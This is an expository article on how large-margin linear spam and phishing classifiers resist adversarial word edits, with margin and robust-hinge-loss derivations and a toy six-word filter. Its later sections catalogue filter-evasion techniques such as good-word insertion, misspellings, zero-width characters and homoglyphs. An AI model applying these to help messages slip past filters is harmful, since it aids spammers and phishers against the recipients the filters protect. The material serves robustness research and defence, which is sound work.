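# Large-margin linear text classifiers and their resistance to adversarial word changes

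## How linear text classifiers score messages, and what an attacker can change

A linear text classifier sorts messages into two classes by adding up a weight for each word and comparing the total with a threshold. Its best-known uses are spam and phishing filters. Linear classifiers are fast and easy to inspect because each word's contribution to a decision is a single number. Demontis, Russu and colleagues note in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) that the open-source filter SpamAssassin uses a linear classifier.

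People who send spam rewrite it to get past filters, so a filter needs to be accurate on rewritten spam as well as ordinary mail. A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that places the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the messages in its training set. This distance, called the margin, may prevent a sender from flipping the decision by changing only a few words, depending on what the margin measures and which changes the sender can make.

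### From a message to a vector

The classifier works on numbers, so each message is first converted into a vector, which is a list with one entry, or feature, for every word in a fixed vocabulary. The usual representation is the bag of words, which records whether each word occurs in the message, or how often, and ignores word order, so "free winner click" and "click winner free" produce the same vector.

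In the binary version, an entry is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not, while in the count version it is the number of times the word occurs. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), the spam filters SpamBayes and DSPAM ignored repeats of a word within a message, but POPFile counted every one.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies each word's count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. A common choice is log(N/n), where N is the number of training messages and n is the number that contain the word. With 10,000 training messages, a word found in 100 of them gets a factor of about 4.6, and a word found in 5,000 gets about 0.7. Many systems then rescale each message's vector to length one so that long and short messages are comparable.

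In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, Joachims used this scaled and normalised form. His training set of 9,603 Reuters news stories contained 9,962 distinct terms after he dropped common words such as "and" and any word with fewer than three occurrences. A single story uses only a small part of these terms, so nearly all the entries in its vector are zero. Joachims also ranked the terms by how informative they were about one news topic, and a simple classifier trained on only the lowest-ranked terms still did much better than chance. He concluded that a good text classifier should combine evidence from many words and that discarding most of them loses information. Such a classifier also gives an attacker thousands of words with at least some weight to choose from.

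### The score

Write x for the vector of a message, w for the vector of weights and b for a constant. The score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

and the classifier labels the message by the sign of this number. Positive means spam or phishing throughout.

A filter with a vocabulary of six words is enough to show the arithmetic. It uses binary features, and its constant b is −0.5.

| Word | Weight | Entry for "free winner click" | Contribution |
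|---|---|---|---|
| free | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| winner | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| click | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| meeting | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| agenda | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| thanks | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions of the words in "free winner click" add up to 3.0, and adding b = −0.5 gives a score of 2.5, so the classifier labels the message spam. It labels "meeting agenda" legitimate because that message scores −0.9 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −2.1. Words outside the vocabulary don't change the score, so a message with none of the six words scores −0.5 and passes. Raising b would catch more spam but also block more legitimate mail.

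### The margin and the SVM

Training sets w and b from messages that people have already labelled. Many different settings may separate the same spam from the same legitimate mail, and the SVM chooses among them by distance. The points that score exactly zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. The weights fix its direction and b fixes its position. The straight-line distance from a message x to the boundary is

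|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a correctly classified message this distance is its margin. The margin of the classifier is the smallest such distance over the training set.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number rescales every score without changing any decision, so the scale is arbitrary. The hard-margin SVM fixes the scale by requiring every spam message in the training set to score at least +1 and every legitimate message to score at most −1. This is written y(w·x + b) ≥ 1, where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The closest messages then score exactly +1 or −1, and their distance from the boundary is 1/‖w‖₂. The smallest weights that meet the requirement therefore give the widest margin, so training minimises ½‖w‖₂².

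A solution exists only if some flat boundary separates the two classes without error. Text often meets this condition because its vectors have so many dimensions. Joachims reports that it held for every category he tried in Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, and for many of the Reuters topics. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced the soft-margin SVM, which extends the method to training sets that no flat boundary separates.

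The soft-margin version lets a message break the requirement at a price, the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

Suppose that the training set of the six-word filter contains three messages, all labelled spam. "Free winner click" scores 2.5 and costs nothing. "Click" alone scores 0.3, which is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and costs 0.7. A spam message with none of the six words scores −0.5 and costs 1.5. Training minimises

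½‖w‖₂² + C × (the sum of the hinge losses).

The first term penalises large weights, which is a form of regularisation. The parameter C sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Raising C increases the penalty on messages that are too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Training then leaves fewer such messages, but the weights are larger and 1/‖w‖₂ is smaller. Lowering C has the opposite effect.

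People usually choose C for accuracy. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, trained their spam SVMs with the value of C that best separated spam from legitimate mail in cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest). None of those messages had been modified in an attack, so the width of the margin in such a filter is a by-product of tuning for normal conditions.

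The solution also shows where each word's weight comes from. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues give the weight vector as a sum over training messages, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient αᵢ is between 0 and C. The coefficient is zero for every message that is correctly classified and outside the margin, so only messages that lie on the margin or violate it affect the weights. With binary features, the weight of "meeting" is the total coefficient of the spam messages that contain it minus the total for the legitimate messages that contain it. A word that appears only in messages with zero coefficients gets a weight of zero, however common it is.

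The original argument for a wide margin was statistical. Maximum-margin training generally reduces error on new messages if they come from the same source as the training data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues call this condition stationarity, and a spammer who rewrites messages in response to the filter violates it. The claim that distance from the boundary also protects against deliberate edits therefore needs a separate argument.

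### Other ways to arrive at the weights

Several of the main experiments on word-level attacks used naive Bayes or logistic regression, sometimes alongside an SVM. Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that both produce a score of the same form.

Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent within each class. The logarithm of the odds that a message is spam is then a sum:

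log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)].

A word that occurs in 3% of spam and 0.3% of legitimate mail adds log 10, or about 2.3, to a message's score when present. Absent words also contribute fixed amounts, which can be absorbed into the weights and the constant, so the score remains linear.

Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call a maximum entropy filter, assumes that the log odds equal w·x + b and picks the weights that make the correct labels most probable given the words. Like the SVM, it focuses on the boundary between the classes, whereas naive Bayes models how each class generates its messages. Lowd and Meek also used a Gaussian prior to keep the weights small, which has the same effect as the SVM's penalty on ‖w‖₂².

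The training criterion affects the weights. Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes and logistic regression filters on the same labelled messages from Hotmail users, with just under 290,000 features, and set each to block 10% of legitimate mail. Logistic regression let through 31% less spam. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. The most negative weight was −0.63 for logistic regression and −0.13 for naive Bayes, although the average negative weight was nearly the same in both (about −0.02). Experiments on either model are good evidence about linear scoring in general, but the number of words an attacker needs depends on the weights from the particular training run.

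### Evasion at the level of words

An evasion attack alters a message after training so that the classifier mislabels it, while a poisoning attack tampers with the training process, typically by inserting or modifying training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. In an evasion attack, the weights stay fixed and the attacker controls only the message.

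Three kinds of edit matter for a bag of words:

- Good-word insertion adds words that the classifier associates with legitimate mail. With binary features, each new word switches an entry from 0 to 1.
- Bad-word obfuscation disguises words that the classifier associates with spam, as when a spammer writes "che4p" for "cheap". The entry for "cheap" goes from 1 to 0, and the misspelling has no weight until someone retrains the filter on messages that contain it.
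- Substitution replaces a word with another of similar meaning. It switches one entry off and, if the replacement is in the vocabulary, another one on.

The edited message must still serve the attacker's purpose. Demontis and colleagues note that too much obfuscation makes a spam email unreadable. Replacing a word with a synonym can weaken the pitch. Inserting words leaves the original text intact, which is one reason insertion has received so much attention.

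An attacker can try to flip the classifier's decision with as few word changes as possible, or to push the score as low as possible within a fixed limit on changes. The smallest number of permitted word changes that flips the decision is the message's minimum edit count. Biggio, Corona and colleagues prefer to test classifiers by lowering the score as far as possible, because a defender can stop messages that barely cross the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. The minimum edit count is easier to interpret. Both measures depend on which edits the experimenter allows, so edit counts from two experiments are comparable only if the rules were similar.

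How well an attacker can choose words depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the vocabulary, the weights and the threshold. An attacker with only query access can submit test messages and see how the filter labels them. An attacker with neither this knowledge nor query access has to guess, for instance from word frequencies in public text. Lowd and Meek call the query-based attacks active and the guesswork passive, and they observe that active attacks require user-level access to the filter. In an intermediate case, an attacker who knows the features and the training algorithm but not the weights can train a surrogate model to imitate the target and use it to choose edits.

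Attackers rarely have full knowledge of a filter, but researchers assume they do because this gives the worst case. A filter that withstands an attacker who can read its weights does not depend on keeping them secret. Even if a filter fails against such an attacker, it may be hard to beat for one who has to guess the weights.

### Measuring the size of a change

A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a change. Let d be the new vector minus the old one. The L1 norm of d adds up the absolute values of its entries. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry. If a spammer adds four new words to a message with binary features, d has four entries equal to 1, so its L1 norm is 4, its L2 norm is 2 and its L-infinity norm is 1. With binary features, the L1 norm counts the entries that changed.

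The appropriate norm depends on which changes the attacker wants to avoid. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) recommends L1 where changing a few features a lot is easier than changing most of them slightly, and L2 otherwise. Demontis and colleagues call the corresponding attacks sparse and dense. They give text as an example of a sparse attack, since the sender wants to change as few words as possible, and images as an example of a dense one, since a slight blur from small changes to every pixel is less conspicuous than a few specks of the wrong colour.

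Each norm has a dual norm, which measures how far a change of size one can move the score for given weights. Take a classifier with only two weights, 3 and 4, whose features can take any value:

- If the change has L1 norm one, the best use of it is to spend everything on the second feature. The score moves by 4, the largest weight.
- If the change has L-infinity norm one, both features can move by a full unit, and the score moves by 3 + 4 = 7.
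- If the change has L2 norm one, the best choice is (0.6, 0.8), and the score moves by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

If an attacker changes a message's feature vector by an amount of size one, measured in the L1, L-infinity or L2 norm, the score can move by at most the L-infinity, L1 or L2 norm of the weights, respectively. L1 and L-infinity are therefore dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. The term ½‖w‖₂² in SVM training penalises the L2 norm of the weights, which is the most that a change of straight-line length one can move the score.

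## Why a wide margin tolerates small changes to the input

A linear score is a sum, so the effect of a given change to a message is easy to calculate. That calculation gives the smallest change that can flip a decision. It also gives a reason for wide margins that doesn't require future messages to resemble the training data.

### The distance to the boundary

Let x be a message's vector and s = w·x + b its score. Changing x to x + d changes the score to

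w·(x + d) + b = s + w·d,

so the score moves by w·d, whatever the message contained before. The dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·d can take when d has size one. A change of size ‖d‖ can therefore move the score by at most that many times as much:

|w·d| ≤ ‖w‖* ‖d‖.

To flip the label, the change has to bring the score to zero or past it, which requires |w·d| ≥ |s|. Putting the two inequalities together gives

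‖d‖ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

No change smaller than the right-hand side can flip the label. The bound is exact because some direction attains the dual norm, and a change of this size in that direction brings the score to zero. The right-hand side is therefore the distance from x to the boundary, in whichever norm measures d. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use the L2 version of this distance in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* to measure a classifier's robustness on a single input.

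In the L2 norm, the shortest route to the boundary runs along the weight vector itself:

d = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) w.

In the six-word filter, the squared weights add up to 4.54, so ‖w‖₂ is about 2.13. "Free winner click" scores 2.5, so its distance from the boundary is 2.5 / 2.13, or about 1.17. The shortest change that reaches the boundary moves each feature in proportion to its weight, lowering "free", "winner" and "click" by 0.66, 0.55 and 0.44 and raising "meeting", "agenda" and "thanks" by 0.50, 0.39 and 0.22. A sender can't add 0.39 of the word "agenda", so the L2 distance fits word edits poorly, but it is still a lower bound on the length of any change that flips the label.

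The same message's distance from the boundary depends on the norm, so the distance is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated. The distance is 2.5 / 1.2, or about 2.08, in the L1 norm, because the largest weight is 1.2. It is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 in the L-infinity norm, because the absolute weights add up to 5.

The distance to the boundary describes the worst direction of change, and most directions are far less harmful. With n features, a random change of length one typically moves the score by only about ‖w‖₂/√n, because most of the change runs parallel to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues prove that random noise must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor proportional to √n to have a comparable effect on a linear classifier. They also tested a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length one. Changes aimed at the boundary flipped the label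 at an average length of 0.08, whereas random changes could reach an average length of 0.97 before more than 1% of them flipped it. Similarly, a text filter that copes with accidental typing errors may still be close to the boundary in the direction an attacker would choose.

### The worst distance over the training set

Hard-margin training minimises ‖w‖₂, which maximises 1/‖w‖₂, the L2 distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training message. Every training message therefore keeps its label under any change with an L2 length below 1/‖w‖₂. No other linear classifier that separates the same training set has a larger bound that holds for every message.

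Another classifier may still place its boundary farther than the SVM does from some training messages. Suppose the training set contains only "free winner click", labelled spam, and "meeting agenda", labelled legitimate. The six-word filter places its boundary 1.17 from the spam message and 0.99 from the legitimate one, so its margin is 0.99. The two vectors differ in five entries, so they are √5, or about 2.24, apart. The SVM puts its boundary halfway between them, 1.12 from each. This is 0.05 closer to the spam message than the six-word filter's boundary, and 0.13 farther from the legitimate one.

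The distance formula also applies to new messages, but the margin is measured only on the training messages, so new ones can be closer to the boundary. A spam message that consists of "click" alone scores 0.3 on the six-word filter and is only 0.14 from the boundary. If it arrives after training, a wide margin on the training set does not guarantee that the filter will still label it as spam after a small change.

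### The robust hinge loss

When the classes overlap, no boundary gives every message a positive margin, and the SVM adds up hinge losses instead. The same reasoning shows what happens to one message's loss if an adversary may change its vector by up to ε in some norm. The adversary wants to maximise

max(0, 1 − y(w·(x + d) + b)) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The hinge loss never falls as y times the score decreases, so the adversary's best choice is the d that makes y(w·d) as small as possible. By the definition of the dual norm, the smallest possible value is −ε‖w‖*. Substituting it gives the robust hinge loss:

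max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*).

Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, analyzes the L2 case, in which the adversary pushes the point straight towards the boundary, and across it if the allowed change is large enough. This moves a spam message against the weight vector and a legitimate message along it.

With the robust loss, a message has zero loss only if y times its score is at least 1 + ε‖w‖*. For the six-word filter with ε = 0.5 in the L2 norm, this raises the threshold by 0.5 × 2.13, or about 1.07, to 2.07. "Free winner click" scores 2.5, so its loss is still zero. The loss for "click" rises from 0.7 to 1.77, and for the spam message with none of the six words it rises from 1.5 to 2.57. The total loss for the three messages rises from 2.2 to 4.33.

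An adversary with a fixed budget can do more damage when the weights are larger, so training on this loss discourages large weights even without a separate penalty. Ordinary SVM training also penalises large weights, usually for statistical reasons, so it may already amount to training against some kind of adversary.

### Regularisation as protection against disturbed training data

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that it does, under certain conditions. Take m training messages, and let an adversary add a disturbance δᵢ to each vector xᵢ. The adversary has a total budget c for the whole training set:

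‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c.

Suppose also that no linear classifier separates the training set without error. Choosing w and b to minimise the largest total hinge loss that this adversary can cause is then equivalent to minimising

c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The second expression contains no adversary. It is the ordinary hinge loss on undisturbed data plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

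The proof fixes any w and b and shows that the adversary can raise the total hinge loss by c‖w‖* and by no more.

1. *The adversary can achieve this much.* Since the data are not separable, w and b misclassify at least one message. Its hinge loss is already positive, so any further push in the wrong direction raises the loss by the full amount that the score moves. If the adversary spends the whole budget on this message, the score moves by c‖w‖* and the total loss rises by the same amount.

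2. *The adversary cannot achieve more.* Suppose that the adversary divides the budget into shares c₁, …, cₘ that add up to c. The score of message i moves by at most cᵢ‖w‖*, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the score moves. The total increase is therefore at most (c₁ + … + cₘ)‖w‖* = c‖w‖*.

3. *The two problems coincide.* The worst-case loss equals the penalised loss for every choice of w and b, so the same choices minimise both.

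For example, these weights make the six-word filter misclassify one of the three spam messages. With a total L2 budget of 0.5, the adversary can add about 1.07 to the loss by changing the misclassified message, changing the message "click", or dividing the budget between them. Using the whole budget on "free winner click" would add nothing, because that message would still score 1.43. The worst-case total loss is 2.2 + 1.07 = 3.27, compared with 4.33 when each message has its own budget of 0.5.

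Xu and colleagues state the theorem for a wider family of disturbances. The adversary must be able to use the whole budget on any one message. Whether it can also divide the budget among several messages does not change the resulting penalty. The theorem also allows any additional penalty on w and b.

Standard SVM training penalises ½‖w‖₂² rather than c‖w‖₂, but Xu and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent after a change in the trade-off parameter. Comparing the conditions for a minimum shows that an SVM trained with parameter C has an implied total budget of c = ‖w‖₂/C, where w is the trained weight vector. For example, if training with C = 1 on 10,000 messages produced a weight vector of length 2.13, the implied budget would be 2.13 for the whole set, or about 0.0002 per message.

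### What the theorem leaves open for a spam filter

The shared budget suits accidental noise better than spam. Independent disturbances are unlikely to be at their worst for every message at once. Xu and colleagues therefore criticise earlier methods that gave each message its own budget, which they call box-type uncertainty. The smallest box that contains their disturbance set allows a total disturbance of mc, and they consider the resulting penalty overly conservative. A spammer, however, can rewrite every message in a campaign, and editing one copy does not use up the effort available for the next. The robust hinge loss, with a separate ε for each message, models that attack better.

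The shared-budget and separate-budget models are easy to confuse. In the abstract, Ginodi describes the theorem as covering an adversary who moves each point within a ball of fixed radius, but later in the thesis acknowledges that the parameter relates to the entire data set. Mathematically, a shared budget puts the weight penalty outside the hinge losses, where it counts once, while separate budgets put it inside each hinge loss, where it counts for every message the adversary can push below the required margin.

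The theorem also concerns the loss on disturbed training messages. It does not guarantee that a given message will keep its label, since some messages can remain on the wrong side of the boundary even when the total hinge loss is as low as possible. It also does not directly cover messages that arrive later. Xu and colleagues relate the theorem to these later messages by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. They pair test messages with training messages of the same class no more than a distance c away, and prove that the share of messages they can pair approaches 100% as both sets grow.

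That argument assumes that training and test messages come from the same source, so it does not cover a sender who reacts to the filter. It also holds only as the number of messages grows without bound. The proof divides the space of possible messages into small cells and requires each cell to contain matching numbers of training and test messages. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so for a vocabulary of 10,000 words the proof gives no useful estimate of how many messages would be enough.

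The choice of norm also limits the result. A penalty on the L2 norm of the weights corresponds to disturbances measured in the L2 norm. Xu and colleagues describe this as assuming that the disturbance is spherical, meaning that the adversary can change the input equally easily in any direction. They recommend choosing a penalty that matches the expected disturbance.

### Why text tends to be separable

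The remaining condition, that no linear classifier separates the training data, often fails for text. In Joachims's 1998 paper, the medical abstracts and many of the news topics were linearly separable. Joachims expected SVMs to cope with a large vocabulary because their protection against overfitting depends on the margin and not on the number of features. He also cited earlier theoretical and experimental work in which similar algorithms did well when many words matter but each document contains few of them. In a longer version of the paper, he explained that faulty data often caused the other news topics to be inseparable. Examples included stories whose body consisted of the words "blah blah blah" and stories that human indexers had plainly put in the wrong category.

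In *A Statistical Learning Model of Text Classification for Support Vector Machines*, Joachims (2001) measured the margins and reported them as R²/δ², where δ is the margin and R is the length of the longest document vector. The ratio corrects for scale, since doubling every vector also doubles the margin without making the task easier. Its inverse square root, δ/R, gives the margin as a fraction of the longest vector's length. The table lists four categories that the SVM separated without training error.

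| Category | Collection | R²/δ² | Margin as a share of the longest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| corn | Reuters news stories | 378 | 5.1% |
| course | WebKB university web pages | 519 | 4.4% |
| earn | Reuters news stories | 1,143 | 3.0% |
| pathology | Ohsumed medical abstracts | 11,614 | 0.9% |

Joachims calls such margins large, and they are by the statistical standard he applies. For separable data and a boundary through the origin, the expected error of an SVM trained on n documents is at most the expected value of R²/δ² divided by n + 1. This bound is low when R²/δ² is small compared with the number of training documents. It does not include the number of features, which ranged from about 27,700 to 38,700 in these collections. A margin of 3% of the length of the longest vector can therefore be wide enough for good accuracy on ordinary documents, but the bound does not address whether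 it is wide enough to withstand deliberate edits.

To explain where the margin comes from, Joachims modelled each document as fixed numbers of words drawn from different groups. In his example, every document has 50 words from a dictionary of 11,100. A positive document contains four words from a group of 200 moderately common words and nine from a group of 3,000 rare ones, while a negative document contains one from each. For two more groups of the same sizes, the counts are reversed. The other 35 words in each document do not indicate its class.

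Suppose that group i has fᵢ words, of which a positive document contains pᵢ and a negative document nᵢ. Joachims considers classifiers that give every word in a group the same weight. All positive documents then receive the same score, and so do all negative ones, which reduces the SVM's many requirements to two. Solving the simplified problem shows that some linear classifier has a margin δ with

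δ² ≥ (PN − Q²) / (P + 2Q + N),

where P = Σ pᵢ²/fᵢ, N = Σ nᵢ²/fᵢ and Q = Σ pᵢnᵢ/fᵢ. In the illustration, P and N are both about 4.179 and Q is about 4.113, so the margin is at least 0.18 when the features are word counts. Documents that fit the model exactly are always separable if the two classes differ in at least one group.

### Separable data and separate budgets

The equivalence that Xu and colleagues prove does not hold when the training messages are separable. For any boundary that keeps every training message more than c away, scaling up w and b leaves the boundary in place but moves every score further from zero. With enough scaling, even the disturbed messages score beyond +1 or −1 on the correct side, and the worst-case loss is zero. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore no longer selects the widest margin. The penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because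 that part of the proof holds whether or not the data are separable, but the two may no longer be equal.

For these data, giving each message its own budget leads to a cleaner result. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, study linear classifiers without the constant b and require every training message to satisfy

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 + εᵢ‖w‖₂,

so that message i still meets the hard-margin requirement after any L2 change of up to εᵢ. Among the weight vectors that do this, they choose the shortest. If all the budgets equal the same ε, a solution exists exactly when ε is smaller than the ordinary hard margin, and it points in the same direction as the ordinary hard-margin solution. Subtracting the same amount from every message's distance does not change which boundary keeps the closest message furthest away. The ordinary hard-margin SVM thus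 already provides the best possible protection against equal L2 changes to all its training messages.

The boundary can change when an adversary can disturb some points more than others. In simulations with 100 points, Salehi and Hassibi let an adversary disturb 40% of the data, and their classifier made fewer errors than the ordinary one when the disturbances were large.

Budgets are also unequal in spam filtering, because spammers rewrite their messages and legitimate senders generally do not. A classifier with a constant b can easily account for this difference. Suppose that each spam message has budget ε and each legitimate message has none. The classifier must then satisfy w·x + b ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖₂ for spam and −(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for legitimate mail. Substituting b = b′ + ½ε‖w‖₂ gives both classes a budget of ½ε. The solution therefore has the same direction as the ordinary hard-margin SVM, with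 its boundary moved towards the legitimate messages. Under the L2 norm, a defender who has separable data and expects only the spam to change can keep the ordinary SVM's word weights and adjust the threshold.

### A ceiling set by the class averages

Training cannot make the margin wider than the data allow. Fawzi and colleagues derive a limit on the robustness of any linear classifier from the distance between the average members of the two classes. A simple version of their argument uses signed distances, which are positive for correctly classified messages and negative for misclassified ones.

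Let μ₊ be the average vector of the spam messages and μ₋ that of the legitimate messages, and suppose that the two classes are equally common. The average signed distance is half the average for spam plus half the average for legitimate mail:

½(w·μ₊ + b)/‖w‖* − ½(w·μ₋ + b)/‖w‖* = w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (2‖w‖*).

The constant b cancels. By the definition of the dual norm, w·(μ₊ − μ₋) is at most ‖w‖* times ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, so

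average signed distance ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

The right-hand side does not depend on the weights or the training method. It is also an upper bound on the margin, because the smallest distance in a set is at most the average. This bound on the margin holds even if the classes are not equally common, because the smallest distance is at most the average within each class, and so at most the midpoint of the two class averages.

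When the training set contains only "free winner click" and "meeting agenda", each message is the average of its class. The messages' average distance from the boundary can therefore be at most half the distance between them, which is 1.12. The SVM reaches this maximum exactly. The six-word filter, with distances of 1.17 and 0.99, averages 1.08.

Fawzi and colleagues count the distance to the boundary as positive even for misclassified inputs, so their bound includes an extra term that grows with the error rate. For balanced classes and b = 0, this term is 2M times the error rate, where M is the largest length of any input. The signed version needs no such term. In their experiment with handwritten digits, half the distance between the class averages was 0.14 and the linear SVM's average distance was 0.08. For photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the figures were 0.06 and 0.04. The SVM's training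 error on the photographs was 14.5%, which would make the extra term 0.29, so the full bound is loose in that case. These experiments used images, so they illustrate the size of the ceiling but don't establish it for text.

A linear classifier can be perfectly accurate even when the ceiling on its robustness is low. Fawzi and colleagues construct images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, then add a small constant a to every pixel of the vertical ones and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the two classes without error by summing the pixels. The ceiling for an image of n pixels is √n × a, so it approaches zero as a shrinks, while accuracy stays at 100%. High accuracy on unmodified messages is therefore no evidence that a linear filter tolerates much change to its input before its decisions flip.

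Joachims's model shows how the ceiling arises in text. If every word in a group occurs equally often, the average positive document contains each word of group i pᵢ/fᵢ times, and the average negative document contains it nᵢ/fᵢ times. The squared distance between the class averages is then

Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ)²/fᵢ.

In his 50-word illustration this is about 0.133, and half the distance is 0.18. That equals the lower bound from his margin formula, so no linear classifier can do better there than one that gives every word in a group the same weight.

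The sum grows when each document contains more words typical of its class and shrinks when the class draws those words from a larger vocabulary. If every group in the illustration had twice as many words and each document still contained the same number from each, the ceiling would fall from 0.18 to 0.13. Real text can be very varied in this way. Joachims shows four Reuters stories about corporate acquisitions that share no content words, although each contains good keywords for the topic. Better training cannot raise the ceiling that such variety imposes on a linear classifier, so raising it requires different features, such as a single count for several words with similar meanings.

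## How a changed word becomes a change in the features

The margin is a distance between vectors, so the effect of a spammer's edit depends on how far it moves the text's vector. That distance depends on how the classifier converts text into features, and an edit that a reader barely notices can move the vector a long way.

### Words and word pairs

With binary features for single words, inserting a new word or deleting one that occurs only once changes one entry in the feature vector. Replacing such a word with a new one changes two entries, so the change has an L1 norm of 2 and an L2 norm of √2, or about 1.41.

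A misspelling usually acts as a deletion, so "fr3e winner click" scores 1.3 on the six-word filter, the same as "winner click". Some systems instead assign all unknown words to one shared feature, which Pajola and Conti (2021) write as "UNK" in *Fall of Giants*. The misspelling then switches "free" off and UNK on. If unknown words are more common in spam than in legitimate mail, UNK tends to have a positive weight, which offsets part of the attacker's gain. With binary features, this offset applies only once per message, however many words the sender misspells.

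Changes to spacing can do more damage per keystroke. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a paper on hate-speech detection, treats them as a separate type of attack. Deleting the space in "free winner" produces one unknown word, which switches off two features and lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.3. Splitting "winner" into "win ner" switches off one feature, and switches another on if "win" is in the vocabulary.

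Many classifiers also have features for pairs of neighbouring words, or bigrams, which preserve some of the word order. Suppose a sender replaces "free" with "complimentary" in "claim your free prize today". The edit removes "free", "your free" and "free prize", and adds "complimentary", "your complimentary" and "complimentary prize". Six entries change, so the L2 norm of the change is √6, or about 2.45. The table gives the largest number of binary entries that each edit can change in the middle of a message.

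| Edit | Single words only | Single words and bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a word | 1 | 4 |
| Delete a word | 1 | 4 |
| Replace a word with another known word | 2 | 6 |
| Misspell a word so that it is unknown | 1 | 3 |
| Swap two neighbouring words | 0 | 6 |

With three-word sequences included, replacing one word can change up to 12 entries. The number is often lower because vocabularies omit most rare sequences. Changing six entries also does not necessarily move the score six times as far as changing one, since training may spread the weight that "free" alone would have had across "free", "your free" and "free prize".

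### Character sequences, invisible characters and look-alike letters

Other classifiers use character n-grams, sequences of n consecutive characters. Counting the space on each side, "guaranteed" contains ten 3-grams. Changing it to "guarant3ed" removes "nte", "tee" and "eed" but leaves the other seven, whereas a classifier based on whole words loses its only feature for the word. Short words keep a smaller share of their 3-grams: "fr3e" retains just one of the four in "free". *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites earlier work on identifying authors in which n-gram representations, unlike word-based models, withstood deliberate misspellings.

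*Estimating Sequence Similarity from Read Sets for Clustering Next-Generation Sequencing data* (2017) proves an exact limit on how much a one-character edit can change the 3-gram counts of a DNA sequence, and the argument applies equally to text. Replacing a character removes at most three 3-grams and adds at most three, so the L1 norm of the change in counts is at most 6. Inserting a character removes at most two and adds at most three, so the limit is 5, and deletion is the reverse. For n-grams of any length n, the limits are 2n for a replacement and 2n − 1 for an insertion or deletion. If a classifier uses every length from one to five, a single replacement can therefore change its counts by a total of up to 30.

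Some edits change the text without changing its appearance. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters of zero width. A sender can place one inside "hate", and the word looks the same but no longer matches its entry in the vocabulary. Pajola and Conti identify 24 characters suitable for this attack. They also describe a 2018 phishing method in which attackers put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's detection in Office 365.

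The effect on character features depends on how the classifier handles the unknown character. If it processes one character at a time and discards unknown ones, it recovers "hate" exactly. If it uses n-grams, it loses every sequence that spans the insertion. With n-grams of one to five characters, one invisible character can remove ten sequences, and placing one between every pair of adjacent letters leaves only the single letters. Pajola and Conti tested linear tweet sentiment classifiers by inserting one such character into each negative word. The share of negative tweets labelled positive rose from 15% to 21% with word features and from 12% to 22% with character features, so character n-grams gave no advantage here.

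Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Swapping one for the other removes a word feature, or up to three character 3-grams, just as a visible misspelling would. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that visually similar characters affected human readers only mildly or not at all. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes control characters that reverse the displayed order of text or act as a backspace, so that the stored characters differ from the ones on the screen.

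The message must still arrive with these characters intact. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent ten test messages of each type to an Android phone and an iPhone, over SMS and its successor RCS. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones, but the sending app corrupted the reordering character while the message was being composed.

### What text normalisation restores

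Normalisation rewrites text in a standard form before the classifier extracts its features. A filter can delete invisible characters and replace look-alikes with ordinary letters. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* points to two Unicode Consortium lists for replacing look-alikes, one of characters meant to look identical and one of characters that people commonly confuse. If these steps recover the original text, the features stay the same no matter how many characters the sender altered.

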